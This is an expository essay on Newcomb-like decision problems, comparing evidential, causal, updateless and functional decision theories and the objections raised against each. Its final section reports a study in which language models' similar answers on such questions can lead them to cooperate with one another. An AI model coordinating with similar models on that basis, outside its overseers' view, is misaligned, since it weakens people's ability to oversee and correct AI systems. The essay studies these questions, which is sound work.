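Ellery Eells based a defence of EDT, usually called the tickle defence, on the first possibility. Suppose the gum gene works by causing a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the gene, and chewing adds no further evidence. Given the craving, the gene is equally probable whether or not the agent chews, so under EDT the agent chews.

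This works for agents who know their own desires and act on them, but not all agents do. Yudkowsky designed a case in which agents lack this knowledge. Subjects drink one of two sodas without knowing which. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the drinker $1 million. The other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing, but anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Of the subjects who chose each flavor, 90% had drunk the soda that causes a desire for it. Under EDT, chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, so the agent eats chocolate because doing so is evidence that it has already drunk the $1 million soda.

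Bas van Fraassen found another gap, which Brad Armendt discusses in *Impartiality and causal decision theory* (1988). In his example, each prisoner might choose to confess and then stay silent by mistake, or the reverse, and the two prisoners' tendencies to slip are correlated. A prisoner who knows every belief and desire behind their own choice can still learn something about the other prisoner from a slip.

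The tickle defence is also awkward for anyone drawn to EDT by its recommendation to take one box. If an agent's beliefs and desires explain both its choice and the prediction, and the agent knows them, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Without the defence, EDT recommends one box and chocolate ice cream, while CDT recommends both boxes and vanilla. Anyone who wants a theory that recommends one box and vanilla therefore has to look elsewhere.

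### The psychopath button

Egan's 2007 case is meant to challenge CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if he would die too, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10, leaving things as they are at 0, and his own death at −100. Suppose also that 95% of people who press the button are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who don't. Paul thinks he is unlikely to press it, and puts his overall chance of being a psychopath at 5%.

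- CDT: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so he presses.
- EDT: 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he doesn't.

Most people agree with the evidential answer. The causal calculation uses Paul's opinion of himself before he decided, and leaves out what pressing the button would reveal.

Defenders of CDT reply that Paul should keep recalculating. As he leans towards pressing, he should think it more likely that he is a psychopath, and once that chance passes one in eleven, pressing is worse than doing nothing. He then leans away from pressing, becomes more confident that he is not a psychopath, and finds pressing attractive again. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both argue that this process should settle where the two options are equally good. That blocks the simple argument for pressing, but it doesn't rule pressing out. If Paul does press, he will regret it at once, which Arntzenius counts against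 pressing but Joyce does not.

Ahmed rejects this reply because he thinks deliberation should end in a choice. He defends EDT, but he doesn't accept Egan's argument either, since the same reasoning would make every option irrational in some other problems. Some of his own objections to CDT use cases where the agent believes the universe is deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that some of his objections assume a disputed principle about how to judge a series of choices. On the usual view, a series is rational if each choice in it is.

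### Can agents predict their own choices?

Peterson next discusses an objection to EDT. P(S | A) is usually defined as the probability of S and A together, divided by the probability of A, so an agent using this formula seems to need a probability for its own act while it is still deciding. According to the objection, this is incoherent because one can't reasonably assign probabilities to one's own choices. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, and criticized both EDT and Joyce's version of CDT on this ground.

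Joyce replied that CDT doesn't need probabilities for an agent's own acts, since its formula never divides by the probability of an act, but that agents may have them anyway. He thinks the problem lies in trying to measure them with bets. If someone offers you a bet at good odds that you will go to a party, the bet gives you a reason to go, and so changes the probability it was meant to measure.

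Joyce also argued that agents who regard themselves as free needn't base their beliefs about their own acts on past evidence, because a decision is new evidence about what they will do. Evidential theorists also reply that the 99% figure in Newcomb's problem comes from the predictor's record with other people, so you can use it without first estimating how likely you are to take one box.

These replies seem good enough to defend EDT's formula. If they fail, their failure supports CDT less than it might seem to, because Paul's causal calculation depended on how likely he thought he was to press the button.

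### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took this case from an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is an excellent predictor and has already chosen a city. The man survives only if he is in the other one.

Let *r* be the probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Under CDT, going there gives the man a 1 − *r* chance of survival and staying gives him *r*, so he should go if *r* is below one half. But once he decides to go, he has strong evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so *r* is close to 1 and he should stay. If he then decides to stay, *r* is close to 0 and he should go. Each decision gives him evidence against it, so he can never be confident that CDT's advice is still good when he acts on it. EDT's assessment is stable, but it gives him no reason to prefer one city, since he is almost certain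 to die either way.

The man lacks what Jeffrey calls a ratifiable decision. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best given the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. Jeffrey introduced this idea as part of EDT, hoping to make it agree with CDT, and in Newcomb's problem it does. Deciding to take one box makes you confident that the opaque box is full, and deciding to take both makes you confident that it is empty, but in either case taking both looks $1,000 better. Only the decision to take both is therefore ratifiable.

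The correlated slips cause trouble here too. If an agent can decide on one act and perform another, the act performed may still be evidence about the world after the decision is fixed. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't make EDT match CDT in every case. Joyce went further and argued that the reasons for wanting ratifiable decisions are causal, so a theory that relies on them is no longer purely evidential.

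Causal theorists have also used ratifiability. In the Death in Damascus case, neither city is ratifiable, but flipping a coin to choose between them is, provided that Death can't predict how it lands. If the man decides to flip, he has an even chance of survival whatever he does, so no option looks better than flipping.

Ratifiability can also lead to a worse result. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you choose one of three boxes after a very reliable demon has predicted your choice and filled them accordingly:

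| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If you first think the three predictions are equally likely, red has the highest causal expected utility. Once you decide on red, green looks better, and once you decide on green, transparent does. Transparent is the only ratifiable choice, because after deciding on it you expect £100 from every box. But people who take red almost always get £120, so an agent following EDT takes it.

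J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed a softer test, which measures how far an option falls short of its rival once the agent has decided on it. Paul would think pressing the button 94.5 units worse than not pressing if he had decided to press, but 8.9 units better if he had decided not to. Not pressing falls short by less, so the test favors it, as most people think it should. In Damascus the two cities tie. Jack Spencer objects that in some problems the test forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than any other. How CDT should handle unstable choices remains unsettled.

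It is unclear which theory Peterson prefers. Neither Donovan's slides nor Lipski's review, *Wznowienie filozoficznego wprowadzenia do teorii decyzji*, reports his preference, and the preface to the second edition mentions only new examples. His condition on states in chapter 2 fits CDT, the more common view among philosophers who distinguish the two theories. But the condition is a rule for drawing up decision tables, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about Newcomb's problem.

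## What readers must add to reach updateless and functional decision theory

The index of Peterson's 2017 edition has no entry for Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) or functional decision theory (FDT). LessWrong writers and MIRI researchers developed these three theories as rivals to CDT and EDT. The nearest entry is "constrained maximizer" on page 283, in the discussion of ethics and game theory. This is the philosopher David Gauthier's term for someone who cooperates with others of the same disposition, even when cheating would bring a larger gain. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) lists Gauthier among those who explored similar ideas.

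For Newcomb-like problems, Muehlhauser and crazy88 refer readers to Joyce, Yudkowsky and two other sources rather than to Peterson. They then describe two newer theories. One of these, benchmark theory, comes from a 2011 paper by Ralph Wedgwood and scores an act by comparing its result with what the agent could have had instead. It recommends chewing the gum and not pressing the psychopath button, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

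TDT, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, recommends chewing the gum and taking one box. The agent chooses as CDT would, except that it treats itself as determining the result of an abstract computation, and its own decision is one instance of that computation. If two perfect replicas of a person face the same choice in identical rooms, they run the same computation, so each should choose as if choosing for both. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is the second replica. The gene does not run this computation, so TDT agrees with CDT in the gum case.

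The FAQ has no section on UDT, but it does describe the problem that best explains why anyone would want it.

### Policies instead of acts

The FAQ credits this problem, called counterfactual mugging, to a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

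| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. But once the coin has landed tails, paying neither causes any gain nor gives evidence of one, so an agent following CDT or EDT refuses. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, an agent following TDT also refuses, because it knows how the coin landed. (They write "heads" at this point, but the argument needs tails.)

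An agent following UDT pays. UDT changes both the rows and the columns of Peterson's decision matrix. The rows become policies, each of which specifies an act for everything the agent might observe. The columns include every state the agent thought possible before it observed anything, with the probabilities it assigned then. After seeing tails, an agent following CDT or EDT removes the heads column, while an agent following UDT keeps it.

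An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found the opposite. He argues that the earlier probabilities would still favor avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, replied in a comment on the critique that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like, which here is hummus. Following the best policy differs from ordinary updating only when the result in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

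Parfit's hitchhiker has the same feature. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in the city. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent following CDT or EDT has nothing to gain by paying once it reaches the city. It knows this in advance, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves it to die.

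Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works the same way. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and an agent who takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, the two policies for full boxes compare as follows:

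- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from how the two stories are told.

### Choosing the output of a function

FDT also changes what the agent imagines when it weighs its options. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in the same form. Each recommends the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E(V), but they calculate it differently:

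- EDT: E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its probabilities, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. That variable is the agent's physical act in CDT and the output of the agent's decision function in FDT. In FDT, anything else that depends on the same output therefore changes too, including the choices of exact copies and the forecasts of good predictors.

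In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled the agent's function. The opaque box has a 99% chance of being full if the agent supposes that the function outputs "one box", and a 1% chance if it supposes "two boxes". The expected results are the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

FDT and EDT give different recommendations in the medical case. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, fatal cancer. The lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so the graph has no path from the output of the agent's decision function to the cancer. The risk is the same whichever output the agent supposes, so an agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. FDT therefore recommends both taking one box and smoking, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT allows.

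Yudkowsky and Soares give this success little weight because the story requires an agent that doesn't know its own desires. Also, if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. They advise philosophers to drop the case and offer one about a blackmail letter instead.

In this example, a homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds:

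- there are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter
- there are termites, and the homeowner will not pay

Given the letter, paying proves that the house is fine, so a homeowner following EDT pays. The tickle defence doesn't help, because paying would still prove this to a homeowner with perfect self-knowledge. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, a policy of paying costs $1,000 × (1 − *t*) more on average than a policy of refusing. Agents following CDT or FDT refuse.

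The formula above covers only one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, but they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents. An agent using the simpler formula still pays in counterfactual mugging, because it doesn't discard the heads branch when it sees tails.

### Supposing the impossible

A function always gives the same output for the same input. If an agent's function outputs "one box", supposing it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Soares's toy agent, whose code could only output Two, raised the same difficulty.

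In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent receives the graph *G* ready-made. They don't solve the problem of working out such a graph from observation, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. CDT needs a graph too, but Pearl has explained how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he explains why ordinary mathematical reasoning doesn't show what would happen if FDT gave a different recommendation. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Schwarz also asks what the agent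 may hold fixed. If changing the function's output in one problem also changes its output in another, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in the other problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, and that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about its own predictors. The comparison with conjectures is weaker than it looks, because someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as possible, while an agent that has already worked out its choice must still suppose that it chooses differently. Demski admits that the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it. He thinks none can, partly because an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, which also causes trouble for EDT. If he is right, FDT is no worse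 off than its rivals, but it still lacks an account of its central idea.

It is also unclear which predictors count as running the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor runs nothing like the agent's decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, even though people who take one box end up richer. Demski is willing to accept that recommendation when the predictor is this weak.

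MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical device computes. He describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign only when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of every sum if its minus sign means what ours does, but the same sums as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. Whether a predictor is running your function would then depend on how someone interprets its output. Demski replies that anyone who explains consciousness in terms of computation needs such facts anyway. This reply will persuade only those who already accept that kind of explanation.

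### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up with more. Evidential theorists had long used the same argument, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", in Newcomb's problem.

Peterson's distinction between rational and right decisions doesn't refute defenders of FDT, because they are comparing expected results. A causal theorist could use the distinction to dismiss people who take one box as merely lucky, like King Carl at Narva, who was helped by a blizzard nobody could have foreseen. But anyone can foresee that people who take one box will end up far richer on average.

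It doesn't prove them right either. Peterson judges rationality at the moment of choosing, when the box is already full or empty. The causal theorist James Joyce, whom Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote, imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel admits she wishes she were more like Irene, but she envies Irene's options, not her choice. The predictor knew Rachel's type, so the most she could get was $1,000, and leaving it behind would have made her poorer. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

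Muehlhauser and crazy88 compare this with the gum case. People who don't chew could ask the chewers why they aren't healthy, and the chewers could fairly answer that they had worse genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply to this comparison. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a CDT agent would accept an offer to bind itself to taking one box, because this makes the million more likely. It would decline an offer to bind itself never to smoke, because this would not affect whether it has the lesion. So even a causal theorist should recognize a difference between the two cases. Joyce can accept this and still hold that a reason to change one's type beforehand is not a reason to take one box afterwards.

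*When to take one box, when to take two (2026)* presents a chain of cases that runs from a lesion affecting the desire to smoke, through one affecting the agent's decision rule, to the standard Newcomb problem. The paper defends CDT throughout and asks critics to say where along the chain CDT goes wrong. It argues that FDT should agree with CDT about both lesions, because what other people with the same decision function do makes no difference to a smoker. A defender of FDT would therefore have to locate the mistake later in the chain, where a predictor is introduced.

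Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged. They call a problem "fair" if the result depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor responds only to what an agent does, not to how it decides. A problem would be unfair if its predictor rewarded only agents that follow the rule of picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and we could learn nothing from it about how to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival, but they can't yet define fairness exactly. If a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent, the result depends only on actions, but the game still seems unfair to FDT.

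*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory (2026)* states a similar condition more precisely. The paper shows that the average utility of agents who follow each theory can't settle which theory is best without further assumptions. It adds two assumptions. The first is that the agents' relevant models of the world are correct. The second is that following a theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it recommends. Like the fairness condition, this rules out a world that rewards or punishes agents for the theory itself. Given both assumptions, CDT does better than EDT, and a third theory, which the paper calls PDT, is optimal.

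### Blackmail and bombs

Schwarz thinks some of FDT's advice is insane. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you will never face a similar threat again. FDT tells you to refuse, because a very reliable blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose to avoid it.

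Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of advice. In their version, exposure of the secret would cost the agent $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wants $1,000. An agent who always pays always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while one who always refuses loses $1,000,000, but only when the blackmailer has wrongly expected payment. Refusing is therefore the better policy if the blackmailer makes that mistake less than once in a thousand cases.

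Schwarz agrees that FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, because they receive fewer threats. But CDT agents do much better once a threat has arrived, and he concedes that neither side can prove from neutral premises which comparison matters. He would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak, which would refuse to pay blackmailers and would cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma without needing a new decision theory. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem almost never arises.

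Schwarz also offers a case where following FDT seems to make life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. A commenter objected that if each generation's choice guaranteed the next one's, the story would require an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the choices were probably linked, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this version.

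MacAskill's best-known example, Bomb, has two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted that you would take the right box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation. FDT recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks that if an agent is certain what each option will bring, any plausible theory should recommend the better one, and FDT doesn't do so here.

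Demski compares this to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that betting was irrational. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, so it is the better policy unless death is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. The left box is best by this standard, but the two sides share little, since MacAskill rejects judging a choice by probabilities that the agent has since abandoned.

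A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Wei Dai, raised a further problem with how UDT handles selfishness. Suppose the simulated person also saw a bomb, so you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you care only about yourself, you should take the right box, because a simulation loses nothing by it and a real person avoids burning. But UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it can't represent this preference and in effect makes an agent care about its copies. The commenter thought this was a defect in a theory for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not in one for AI, since it makes little sense to build an AI with them.

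MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it separately to acts and to people. Defecting against your twin can then be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. He expects the best thing to program into an AI to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the AI's computing power and the world it will face. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared FDT with other theories in an evolutionary simulation and argued that its advantages extend to classical game theory problems. But Schwarz and MacAskill already accept that FDT can do well in some environments, so such a simulation doesn't answer their objections.

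### Newcomb-like questions for language models

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two language models are by how often they give the same answer to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. According to the paper's subtitle, signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

Some of the questions test attitudes, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy that chooses later without seeing the first choice. Others test reasoning. In one, Alice is about to face the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, and the model has to answer whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. A mask could help someone who would be tempted to take both boxes if they saw that both were full.

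Agreement is natural to measure here because under FDT it matters a great deal whether the other player reasons as you do. But you can't tell from the score which theory a model's answers fit, since two models that always take both boxes agree just as much as two that always take one.
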